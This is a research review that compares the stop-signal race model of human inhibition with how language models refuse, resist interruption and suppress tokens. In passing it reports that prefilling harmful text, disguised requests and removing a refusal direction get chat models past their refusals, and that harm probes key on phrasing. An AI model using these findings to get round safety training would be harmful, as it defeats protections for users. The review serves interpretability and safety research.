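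In monkeys that stop an eye movement, the neurons that shift the gaze and those that hold it in place belong to one interacting network. In *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007) asked how such a network could behave like a race between independent processes. They used the kind of network mentioned earlier, in which a stop unit inhibits the go unit late and strongly. The go unit's activity can grow undisturbed for most of the trial towards the threshold that triggers the movement, and the interaction is brief. Most of the SSRT passes before the stop unit has any real effect.

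Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0*, proposed the alternative, blocking the go unit's input.

Suppose the go unit gains one point every 5 milliseconds and triggers a movement at 100 points, after 500 milliseconds. If the stop process takes effect at 400 milliseconds, the unit is at 80 points. Direct inhibition then lowers the total, while blocking the input leaves it at 80 or lets it leak away. Either mechanism prevents the movement, but both would be too late at 510 milliseconds. The two models can therefore produce the same inhibition function. To tell them apart, researchers need recordings of the go unit's activity after the stop signal, and even those could look alike if the leak is fast.

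The two mechanisms also imply different things about the go unit's state at 400 milliseconds. Direct inhibition has to overcome a unit that is still receiving input and would otherwise reach the threshold. Blocking the input removes what the unit still needs to reach the threshold, so its 80 points would not have been enough by themselves. Either mechanism can interrupt a movement already in preparation.

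### One decision instead of two processes

In *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, Ma and Yu (2016) propose a model that has no separate stop process. At every moment, the participant uses what she has seen and heard so far to choose between pressing a key and waiting longer. The choice depends on how sure she is about the correct key, how likely she thinks it is that this is a stop trial, and the penalties for mistakes and delays. She stops successfully when waiting remains the better choice until the time to respond runs out.

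In Ma and Yu's experiment, 20 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the direction was harder to see, participants responded more slowly and stopped successfully more often, and their estimated SSRT changed too. Ma and Yu see this as evidence against independent go and stop processes. The race model allows a harder go task to affect both processes, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

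The model itself is a more serious challenge because it reproduces behaviour that researchers usually attribute to inhibition, using only a choice that the person keeps revising. The monkey recordings fit cancellation more naturally, since activity that prepares a movement builds up and then drops after the stop signal. But either a revised decision or a separate stop process could cause that drop.

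### Choosing not to press in a go/no-go task

In a go/no-go task, participants press a key when they see one stimulus, such as an "O", and do nothing when they see another, such as an "X". Psychologists often group it with the stop-signal task as a test of inhibition. Verbruggen and Logan note that the race model can also describe the go/no-go task, with the "O" starting a go process and the "X" a stop process.

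In the go/no-go task, the "X" appears instead of a signal to press, while in the stop-signal task, the stop signal comes after one. A participant in the go/no-go task can identify the letter before choosing whether to press. If she does, she has no press to cancel when she sees an "X". *Neural imbalance between feedback sensitivity and motor inhibition in compulsivity* distinguishes withholding a response before it starts, which the go/no-go task measures, from stopping one that has already started, which the stop-signal task measures.

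Experimenters can make cancellation more likely by showing the "X" rarely and demanding fast responses, so that people start preparing to press before they identify the letter. But the task mainly measures the percentage of wrong presses. A low percentage could come from a fast stop process or from careful selection, and without a variable delay, experimenters have no inhibition function to help tell the two apart.

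Practice makes cancellation even less necessary. In most go/no-go tasks, the same stimulus always means "don't press". Matzke and colleagues describe stop-signal tasks that are similarly consistent, for example when a tone follows every left-pointing arrow. Participants learn to associate that arrow with stopping and may hold back before the tone sounds.

The slot-machine prompt resembles a go/no-go trial in that it gives the model all the information it needs to choose between "Bet" and "Quit" before the answer begins.

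## What a race would predict inside a language model

The race model measures stopping in milliseconds, so applying it to a language model requires a substitute for time. This could be layers within one forward pass or tokens over a whole answer.

### Layers and the missing finish line

A person can press a key before the stop process finishes, but a forward pass produces no output until the last layer. If "Bet" is the leading word halfway through the layers, the later layers can still change that, so a tendency cannot win the race by forming early.

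The layers that oppose betting must act before the pass ends, but every answer takes the same number of layers, so this deadline is the same for every prompt. If a veto fails in such a model, the opposing signal must have been absent or too weak to prevail in the layers that remained. In a person, this would be a trigger failure or a weak stop, not a response that escaped because it was fast. The prediction about fast escapes therefore has no counterpart here.

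Some systems use early exit to save computation: they read a prediction from an intermediate layer and skip the remaining layers if the model's confidence in it is high enough. Such a system could output an early "Bet" without running the later layers.

### Layer depth and human processing time

Layers might still resemble time in a looser sense. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to calculate how unexpected each word was at every layer of 21 models. They then used human reading data to check how well this predicted the effort people put into reading each word.

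Earlier layers best matched fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word (about 200 milliseconds). Later layers tended to match slower measures, including the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and times on the maze task, in which readers choose between two possible continuations. For one collection of stories, the fit to ordinary reading times fell by about 70 per cent from the first fifth of the layers to the last fifth, while the fit to maze times rose almost twentyfold.

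However, depth may reflect the use of context rather than time. Later layers use more context, and choosing the right continuation in a maze task also requires more context than moving the eyes along a line. The pattern was unclear for other measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for something closer to an impulse and its correction. When asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield. The researchers gave 18 language models questions with and without a tempting wrong answer like this, and measured how much each model favored the right answer over the wrong one at each layer.

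Their change-of-mind score measures how much of the wrong answer's largest lead has disappeared by the final layer. If "Chicago" leads by 3 points in a middle layer and "Springfield" wins, the score is 3. If "Chicago" still leads by 1 point at the end, the score is 2. A separate measure, the time to decision, is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although the change-of-mind score did not show this for gender stereotypes or logic problems. On questions about capitals where another city was a tempting answer, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest Llama 3.1 model favoured the right one throughout.

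OLMo-2's late reversal looks like a veto, but ordinary recall could produce it too. Mid-sized models tended to have high change-of-mind scores even on questions without a tempting answer. All the models were base models, which lack the further training that teaches refusal. The score is also the same whether late layers subtract points from "Chicago" or add points to "Springfield".

The measures taken across layers also helped predict people's accuracy, response times and typing corrections, beyond what the model's final probabilities could. But Hu and colleagues compare summaries of the whole path and do not match particular layers to particular moments. Their study comes closest to testing the race model on layers, but no published study appears to have tested it directly, with a stop signal that arrives at different depths.

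### Tokens and human response time

A written token is more like a key press, because the model can't take it back, only follow it with something different. Token counts are also somewhat related to human thinking time. According to MIT News, researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute found that the problems that take people longest to solve also require the most processing from reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer.

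On any given problem, however, token counts don't resemble human response times. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models use more tokens when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right, whereas people spend less time on the trials they get wrong. This is a problem for treating tokens as response time, since the race model predicts that failed stops will be fast.

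A correlation between tokens and response times does not establish that people and models use similar algorithms, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) acknowledges. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computation and suggests that the depth of processing at each token may be a better one. But even if tokens are not a full equivalent of human time, they provide what a stop-signal experiment needs, which is an order of events and a point after which the act has already happened.

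### Four predictions

The predictions below follow from the race model and are not findings. They assume researchers can introduce a danger signal at a chosen layer, for instance by steering, or at a chosen token by inserting text.

A signal that arrives later should fail more often. Suppose that a model gives "Quit" 1 point whatever happens, and that its early layers push "Bet" up by 4 points. The danger signal then arrives with n layers left. In an adding model, each of those layers gives "Quit" another half point. In a cancelling model, each removes a quarter of whatever remains of the push:

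adding: lead of "Bet" = push − 1 − 0.5 × n

cancelling: lead of "Bet" = push × 0.75ⁿ − 1

The table shows the probability of betting for a push of 4 points and a push of 6:

| Layers left | Adding, push of 4 | Adding, push of 6 | Cancelling, push of 4 | Cancelling, push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 5% | 28% | 28% |
| 12 | 5% | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| 8 | 27% | 73% | 35% | 40% |
| 4 | 73% | 95% | 57% | 71% |

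All four columns rise as the signal comes later, like an inhibition function, so a rising curve would not be evidence for cancellation. The two models differ in the effect of a stronger push. In the adding model, 2 extra points always have the same effect as losing four layers. In the cancelling model, the extra points matter when the signal comes late but make almost no difference when 16 layers remain.

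A late signal might also fail simply because the last layers can't use it in the form the researchers added. One control would be to add a pro-betting signal at the same layers and see whether that fails too.

The race model also implies that, among cases where the danger signal arrives at the same layer, "Bet" should have a larger lead beforehand in those where the language model fails to stop and bets anyway. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011) notes that neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, a brain region involved in stopping, respond to stop signals with little difference between successful and failed stops, which suggests that the signal is about equally strong in both. If a language model's failed stops instead had an ordinary early lead for "Bet" and a weak danger signal, they would be trigger failures or weak stops.

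Before the signal arrives, the model's processing should match its processing on a run without the signal. Psychologists have to assume this about people, but in a transformer it's guaranteed because information never flows back to earlier layers or tokens. The comparison is informative only when the danger is in the prompt from the beginning. Researchers could then pair a harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. If the model forms a tendency to comply and cancels it later, its early layers should show that tendency about equally for both requests.

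Finally, strengthening the tendency to bet should leave the stop process unchanged. A veto has to respond to the impulse, but both can be true if recognising danger and opposing the bet are separate steps. In that case, a stronger push towards "Bet" should not change the readout of danger at any layer, but the late layers should suppress "Bet" more.

The next table compares what the inhibition account and its two main rivals, addition and selection from the start, predict for the slot machine and for refusal. Under selection from the start, the model never forms a tendency that it would have to undo.

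| Test | Cancellation | Addition | Selection from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the danger signal later | More bets | More bets | More bets |
| Strengthen the early push | Late layers oppose it more | Late layers oppose it as much as before | Later layers build on the new balance |
| Remove the early push | Late opposition shrinks | Late opposition stays the same | Little push to remove if the model was going to quit |
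| Disable the late opposition | Model bets | Model bets if the early push was ahead | Model still quits, perhaps less decisively |
| Compare a harmful request with a harmless twin | Similar early lean towards complying | Similar early lean towards complying | Lean differs once the layers register the danger |

Delaying the signal is the test that most resembles a stop-signal experiment, but it is also the least useful for choosing between these accounts.

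### Interrupting a model after it has started

Experiments on tokens have come closer to reproducing a stop-signal delay. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues let reasoning models write out their full reasoning on maths and programming problems. The researchers then cut the reasoning at points from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. Each interruption was an end to the reasoning, a request for a faster answer or a change to the problem.

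When the change to the problem came late, accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent. That fits the prediction about late signals, but the models had to take in new information as well as abandon a line of reasoning. With interruptions at the 30 per cent point, about 80 per cent of the errors occurred because the models failed to check and incorporate the update. Adding a short line of guidance to the interruption removed the problem on the two easier sets of maths questions, so on those questions, at least, the models could still change course.

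When a command to stop reasoning came early, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it sometimes as much as ten times longer. A race would not predict this, because an early stop signal should be the easiest to obey. The models had more left to write because they had not yet done the reasoning that the answer depended on.

Some spoken language models listen while they talk, so they can be given a more literal version of the task. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes stopping when a user interrupts. A simulator follows what the model is saying and chooses when to play a recorded interruption. The benchmark then checks that the model falls silent and stays silent while the user continues. Other trials require the model to keep talking while someone else speaks, so a model can't pass by going quiet at every sound.

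To fit a race model to such a system, researchers would have to set the delays themselves and plot the failures against them. They would also have to decide when the go process counts as finished. A key press is over at once, but speech could finish at the end of a word, a sentence or the whole reply.

### Refusing a request that is visible from the start

Most tests of refusal resemble a go/no-go trial, because the harmful request is in the prompt before the answer begins. A model can therefore select a refusal as its opening words without having started to comply.

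Refusal training seems to work largely on the opening words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. They also compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base versions on the same harmful answers. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

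The opening words alone can prevent most harmful answers. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2 per cent.

Researchers also began chat models' answers with harmful text. The more text they supplied, the more often the models continued it, from almost never to over half the time. This resembles an inhibition function, with the head start measured in tokens. But the training offers a simpler explanation than a race. People who write example answers rarely comply for a few words and then refuse, so the model gets little training in stopping partway. It may have almost no stop process at those positions, rather than one that loses a race.

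Changing how a model is trained can extend refusal further into the answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, and the resulting model often resisted attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method that nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Information about the danger may even grow clearer while the model continues to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. As a harmful answer got longer, the model's states at that marker distinguished it more clearly from harmless ones. The states at ordinary words in the answer gave a much weaker signal. This could be a kind of trigger failure, in which evidence for stopping builds up but nothing starts the stop process. However, this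 readout does not show what the model uses when nobody inserts the marker.

Anthropic described a case in 2025 that looks more like a late stop. One of its Claude models received a harmful request in disguised form, began to answer, and refused only after finishing a sentence. The model's internal activity suggested that it had not put the parts of the request together until it had written some of the answer, so its own output in effect served as the stop signal.

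Even then, the refusal seemed to depend on the start of a new sentence, where changing direction is easy. This fits poorly with independent go and stop processes, because if the model can stop only at the end of a sentence, the process that writes the sentence helps determine when it stops. This is also only one case, without the range of delays needed to plot an inhibition function.

### Go/no-go tests on language models

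*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 openly available language models on a text version of the go/no-go task, in which they had to answer "PRESS" to one colour and "WITHHOLD" to any other. On no-go trials, the models wrongly pressed 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 21 per cent for people, but the difference was not reliable. The nine models with 27 billion parameters or more made no wrong presses.

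A perfect score here is weak evidence of inhibition, because the text version has no time limit. The model must also write a word in either case, so "WITHHOLD" is as much a response as "PRESS".

Putting human response times into the text would not solve this. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a model of human cognition, includes go/no-go records from 463 people that list each press and its time in milliseconds. A language model could learn to continue such a record with plausible times, but those times would be predictions about people, not measurements of the model's own processing.

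Models have more trouble with tasks that include a distracting answer. In the Stroop task, participants name a colour and ignore a word that may name a different one. When the two conflicted, the accuracy of the models Hou and colleagues tested fell from 93 to 56 per cent, while people's fell only from 98 to 93. The models answered with the distracting word on 38 per cent of conflict trials, although the largest models made this error much less often.

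de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found something similar with the flanker task, in which the correct response depends on the middle letter of a string. Six models were almost perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one, but only about 40 to 60 per cent correct when they called for the other. The result may reflect weak inhibition, or the models may simply have had difficulty finding the middle of a string, as de Langis and colleagues point out.

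These tasks may not measure a common ability to hold back, either. Hou and colleagues grouped go/no-go, Stroop and flanker as tests of cognitive control, and sorted ten other tasks into four more groups. A model's scores on the other tasks in a group did not reliably improve predictions of its score on the remaining one. About 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well as the psychological ones.

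Models also fail to follow a no-go instruction that covers a whole answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, told six models to answer without reasoning first. The models often wrote out reasoning anyway, more so on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones. Because the instruction comes before the answer, these failures do not show whether the models started to reason and could not stop, or never selected the short answer.

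## Whether earlier layers hold a tendency to act or only recognise danger

The tendency premise for refusal is that a model would answer a harmful request if its later layers did not oppose this. The strongest support comes from *Who's asking?* (2024), in which Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found that a chat model's intermediate layers could still carry harmful content that the model withheld from its final answer.

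The results are weaker than this suggests. The researchers tested a 40-layer chat version of Llama 2 on 100 requests, which were less blatant than usual, and about a tenth of them weren't really harmful. The model's ordinary response rate was 0.39, meaning it began to answer 39 of the requests or showed that it was willing to. The highest rate from any single layer was 0.40, at layer 25. The rate reached 0.55 only when the researchers pooled the layers and counted a request as answered if the text from any of them answered it.

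If layer 25 held a tendency to answer that the remaining layers normally cancel, its readout should turn many refusals into answers. Instead, the number of requests answered rose by one. More responses may have changed, with new refusals offsetting some new answers, but the total shows no general tendency to answer at that layer.

### Why pooling raises the rate

Pooling gives each request many chances to count as a success. Suppose that reading from different layers makes no real difference, so that the model answers the same 39 requests and refuses the same 61 every time. Suppose also that whoever scores the replies mistakes 2 per cent of refusals for answers. At any one layer, this adds about one false success, for a rate of 0.40. Over 13 layers (every second one from 15 to 39), with independent errors, the number of refused requests with at least one false success is

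61 × (1 − 0.98¹³) ≈ 14

The pooled rate would then be 0.53, close to the published 0.55, without any hidden tendency to answer.

Scoring errors of this size are plausible. A second language model scored the replies, and the researchers compared its scores with human ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the human raters was only 0.42, and including the model's scores lowered it to 0.38. Errors at neighbouring layers probably coincide, which would make the inflation smaller than in the example.

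But errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead changed the model's internal picture of the user, pooling the results across layers added only about 4 per cent on average. They conclude that different layers hold safeguards against different requests.

But one of the paper's controls suggests that irrelevant changes also affect the pooled rates. The control shifted the model's picture of the user towards or away from someone who prefers coffee to tea. This gave response rates of 0.45 and 0.40 on its own, and 0.70 and 0.77 when combined with pooling over later layers. A preference for coffee has no obvious bearing on whether a request is harmful, so some of these requests may have been borderline cases where almost any disturbance could change whether the model responded.

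The researchers also read out text from the first five layers, using only requests that the model had refused. Human raters judged this text harmful more often than the ordinary replies, but they also judged it uninformative more often. Because the ordinary replies were all refusals, mistakes and garbled text could raise the harmful share more than they could lower it.

Even if a model's earlier layers do represent harmful content, this may not reflect a tendency to provide it. To refuse to explain how to pick a lock, for example, a model has to work out that the request is about locks.

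### When the words of a refusal appear

Another approach is to follow the opening word of a refusal through the layers, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) did for open-ended questions about hazardous subjects. The paper used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the word was "I", as in "I can't help with that". It opened 99.5 per cent of the model's refusals and 1.7 per cent of its other replies.

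The probability of a refusal word rose gradually, from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen3-8B. In the Claude models described earlier, readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. If the same is true of Llama, signs of refusal appear about as soon as the lens gives meaningful readouts, which leaves little room for an earlier stage in which the model clearly leans towards answering.

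The readout can't rule out such a stage, though, because Epifantsev and colleagues plotted only the refusal word for these questions. A low probability of "I" at layer 12 could mean that another word is ahead, such as "The", which often opens Llama's answers, or that no word is ahead yet. Another problem is that the tuned lens's corrections are fitted to predict the model's final output, so a state that only marks a question as hazardous might already read as "I".

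A refusal word that emerges only in the late layers also doesn't show that the model decided to refuse there. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used the ordinary logit lens on 17 refusals by a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model. The word "sorry" was never the leading prediction before layer 22, and it led in all 17 cases by layer 23. But every reply began "I'm sorry, but I", so the model had already written "I'm" when it predicted "sorry", and a refusal was very likely under way. The late layers may only turn an earlier choice into a particular word. The paper warns that the readout does not locate a causal decision point.

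In one kind of model, the last layers push away from refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama trained to write out its reasoning, using examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On harmful requests, its deep layers made "Okay" and "Alright" more likely and refusal words less likely. In the final layer of the paper's example, those two words shared nearly all the probability, at 55 and 45 per cent.

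The same thing happened whether the model went on to refuse or comply. This model starts its reasoning with "Okay", so the word is weak evidence of what it will eventually answer. Words that sound like compliance are therefore a poor measure of a tendency to comply unless researchers check what usually follows them.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model's middle layers may register that a request is harmful without leaning towards refusing or complying. The refusal direction, the best-known finding about refusal, doesn't settle whether they do. It is the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues found that adding it made Gemma refuse the yoga question and removing it stopped refusal in 13 chat models. But chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the difference could contain a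 representation of harm as well as a push to refuse.

To separate the two, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a model's response doesn't match the harmfulness of the request, such as harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The paper compared the model's state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that begin the model's turn.

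At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, and refused harmless ones resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model answered or refused them. Zhao and colleagues point out that the second pattern could also arise if the model had misjudged how harmful some requests were, so they tested the two directions by steering.

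Their test reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. The prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally doesn't change the "No", although it makes the model refuse the cake request when asked directly. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

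This is good evidence that a model can represent harm separately from refusal. It also suggests that the model first registers harm and then, a few tokens later, forms a refusal. That sequence differs from the one in the inhibition account, since neither state is a push to comply. However, the order is across tokens, so it doesn't by itself show which state appears in earlier layers.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two were most alike around layer 12 and moved apart in the late layers, especially from layer 20 to layer 28. By layer 27, they were nearly at right angles. *HARC* found a similar structure in five model families.

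One reading is that recognition and refusal start out nearly the same and later layers separate them into a signal about the request and a signal about the reply. If so, a state at layer 12 that looks relevant to safety already favours refusal. But Chua and colleagues calculated both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at different tokens, and the model normally refuses the harmful ones. This overlap may explain part of the similarity between the two directions.

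They also found signs of harm recognition while the models were writing harmful replies, so recognising harm evidently doesn't always prevent a model from acting. However, the measure may respond partly to the subject of the text, because the researchers built it by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones.

### How much a harm readout proves

A readout that seems to show a model recognising danger may only be detecting the wording of a request. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In one set of tests, the probes were at least 99 per cent accurate on the original harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the form of the request, accuracy dropped to between 18 and 37 per cent, because the probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. They had learned to rely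 on typical phrasing and on words that often appear in harmful requests.

In an exploratory report on the language model Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace found that a simple readout ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 90 per cent of the time near the very start of training, when the model could have learned almost nothing about harm. After they reworded the test requests to remove shared vocabulary, the figure fell to 60 to 80 per cent.

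The steering test by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the model's answer to a question about harm. A high probe score at layer 10 may mean only that the request contains the word "bomb".

There is a further limit, and this one works in favour of the inhibition account. Subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones removes whatever the two groups share. Suppose that every request, harmful or not, produces a push of 3 points towards answering, and that harmful requests also produce a harm signal of 2:

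| | Push towards answering | Harm signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless requests | 3 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 |

The difference contains the harm signal but not the tendency to answer. The refusal and harmfulness directions could therefore look the same even if that tendency were strong at the start of every reply.

### Ideas that a model is told not to mention

A study of forbidden words shows how easily a concept that can be detected inside a model can be mistaken for an impulse. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that people who tried not to think of a white bear could end up thinking of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B an equivalent task. For example, they asked it to describe an arctic environment and either told it to include a white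 bear, told it not to mention one, or gave no instruction about bears. The prompts covered 17 concepts, including knives and passwords.

The model named the concept in none of its replies when told to avoid it, in 10 per cent when the prompt did not mention it, and in 48 per cent when asked to include it. Probes could still detect the forbidden concept inside the model. At the last token of the prompt, in layer 3, the average probe score was 0.67 when the prompt prohibited the concept and 0.39 when the prompt did not mention it.

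The score at that token fell in deeper layers, but it stayed high when the model was supposed to mention the concept. On a graph, this looks like an early urge to say "white bear" that later layers gradually suppress.

With no instruction, the model mentioned the concept only 10 per cent of the time, so there was little impulse for the prohibition to suppress. The prohibition made the concept easier to detect in the model's internal activity but less likely to appear in the reply. A simpler and obvious explanation for the easier detection is that the model had just read about the concept. The concept also remained detectable when the prohibition described the bear without naming it, which suggests that the probes responded to some of the meaning as well as the word.

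Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to represent a forbidden idea to avoid it. If so, the idea that researchers can read in the model would be part of the process that prevents the act. Their evidence is correlational, so it does not establish whether this is true.

The replies were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that never raised it, with a difference in similarity score of only 0.012. A kitchen description that avoids knives, for example, might still mention a chopping board. The concept had some influence on the text, but much less than we would expect from a state that would make the model name the concept if nothing later countered it.

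### Pretraining as a standing tendency

A defender of the inhibition account might reply that pretraining gives the model a tendency to comply with every request, so the tendency doesn't have to show up as a special response to harmful ones. A pretrained model continues text, and the natural continuation of a question is an answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues make the related argument that refusing conflicts with the objective of pretraining. Refusal training would then inhibit a tendency to answer that is always present.

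This reply fits the limits of the subtraction method, and it has some support. The base version of Llama 2 answered most of the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it.

However, pretrained models refuse some harmful requests even before chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones, while the corresponding chat models refused 90 and 3 per cent. In two of the model families, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the same kind of refusal direction controlled refusal before and after chat training, so this training seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism.

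These base models may have picked up refusals from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data, which their developers have not fully described. LLaMA 1, an older model whose data predate ChatGPT, fit the pattern less well. But Pythia, which was pretrained on an older public text collection called the Pile, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in a later check. When the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often clumsily.

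Next-token prediction can therefore favour refusal. Polite assistants in transcripts often decline dangerous requests, so a model that has read many such transcripts will predict a refusal. Pretraining also seems to provide some of what the model uses to recognise harm. Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining could modestly steer the finished chat model.

The argument from pretraining also infers too much about how a model works now from how it was first trained. Chat training changes the weights that pretraining produced, and the chat model does not run an unchanged copy of the base model first. A habit that chat training has weakened may leave no trace in a particular forward pass, but the inhibition account is correct only if the tendency is present when the model refuses.

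### Signs of a tendency in a single forward pass

A standing tendency to answer should be visible in the gap between words that open an answer and words that open a refusal. Researchers could track this gap at the last token of the prompt for a harmful request and its harmless twin, the comparison proposed earlier. The invented figures below show the score of the answering words minus the score of the refusal words:

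| After layer | Standing tendency: harmful | Standing tendency: harmless | Early recognition: harmful | Early recognition: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | +4 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| 22 | 0 | +5 | −3 | +4 |
| 32 | −5 | +6 | −5 | +6 |

A model with a standing tendency to answer and a model that recognises danger early both refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one, by the same margins. In the first model, answering gains a clear lead on the harmful request, as large as on its harmless twin, and then loses it. In the second, the readouts for the two requests differ as soon as they become meaningful, and answering never leads on the harmful one.

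If answering words led at layer 14, that would not prove the layer holds a tendency to answer, because "The" is a common word and might lead for reasons unrelated to the request. One check would be to ask for the reply in French. The opening words would change, but if the tendency is real, the French answering words should still lead.

Researchers would also have to disable the later opposition, as described earlier, to show that the state behind this lead can produce an answer. If the state comes from pretraining, it should be present at similar layers in the base model and be stronger for harmful requests that the base model answers than for those it refuses.

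## Whether later layers cancel an earlier tendency

Even if a model's early layers did favor answering a harmful request, its late layers would be vetoing that tendency only if its presence caused them to counteract it. They might instead push the output towards refusal whether or not the tendency was present, or put into words a refusal that earlier layers had already determined.

Disabling the late layers could stop a refusal whether those layers add a new tendency, cancel an earlier one or express an earlier signal to refuse. The three cases differ in what the late layers respond to. Suppose a model's early layers raise the score for complying by 2 points and also produce a signal that the model should refuse. A late layer then raises the score for refusing by 3 points. An adding layer computes its response directly from the request, so it gives 3 points regardless of the early push or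 signal. A cancelling layer gives 1 point more than the push toward complying, but only if the signal is present. An expressing layer gives 3 points in response to the signal, regardless of the push.

| Change to the early layers | Adding layer gives refusal | Cancelling layer gives refusal | Expressing layer gives refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Push to comply rises from 2 to 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
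| Verdict removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only experiments that change the earlier tendency can show whether later layers cancel it or express it. The experiments on refusal mostly change the verdict or disable something in the later layers, so the clearest example of cancellation comes from a small model processing ordinary text.

### A head that suppresses copied words

Each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small has several attention heads, separate units that each read from earlier tokens in their own way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one head in the second-to-last layer does.

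After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights show both halves of this mechanism. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96 per cent, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. These figures come from a simplified setting, so the researchers also tested the head on ordinary web text. They removed everything the head does except lowering the scores of earlier words that the model was strongly predicting, and what remained accounted for 77 per cent of the head's direct effect on the output.

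The head's suppression is cancellation as defined earlier, because it depends on the earlier prediction. If researchers disable the components that copy a word, the head has nothing left to suppress, which is one source of the self-repair that complicates activation patching.

The head also suppresses right answers. In "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed some milk to", the next word should be "John", but the head lowers the score for "John" because that word is also copied from earlier in the sentence. The suppression still improves GPT-2's predictions on average, because the model otherwise copies too confidently.

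A similar head could easily produce a false veto in the slot-machine study. The prompt offers both "Bet" and "Quit", and the head would lower the score of whichever option was leading, regardless of risk. Llama 3.1 may not have such a head, but a late push against "Bet" would need to be checked for this effect before anyone called it caution.

### Suppression at the end of the network

Late suppression also occurs in the feedforward networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) calculated which tokens the output of each neuron in these networks would make more or less likely. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium raised the scores of years between 1700 and 2050, and another lowered the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis.

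From about halfway through the model, neurons that promote a group of tokens became steadily more common. In the last layers, the balance shifted suddenly towards neurons that suppress such a group. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

We should expect promotion followed by suppression in a language model on almost any text. If researchers find features that promote betting in one layer and features that oppose it a few layers later, they have to show that the pattern is stronger than it usually is.

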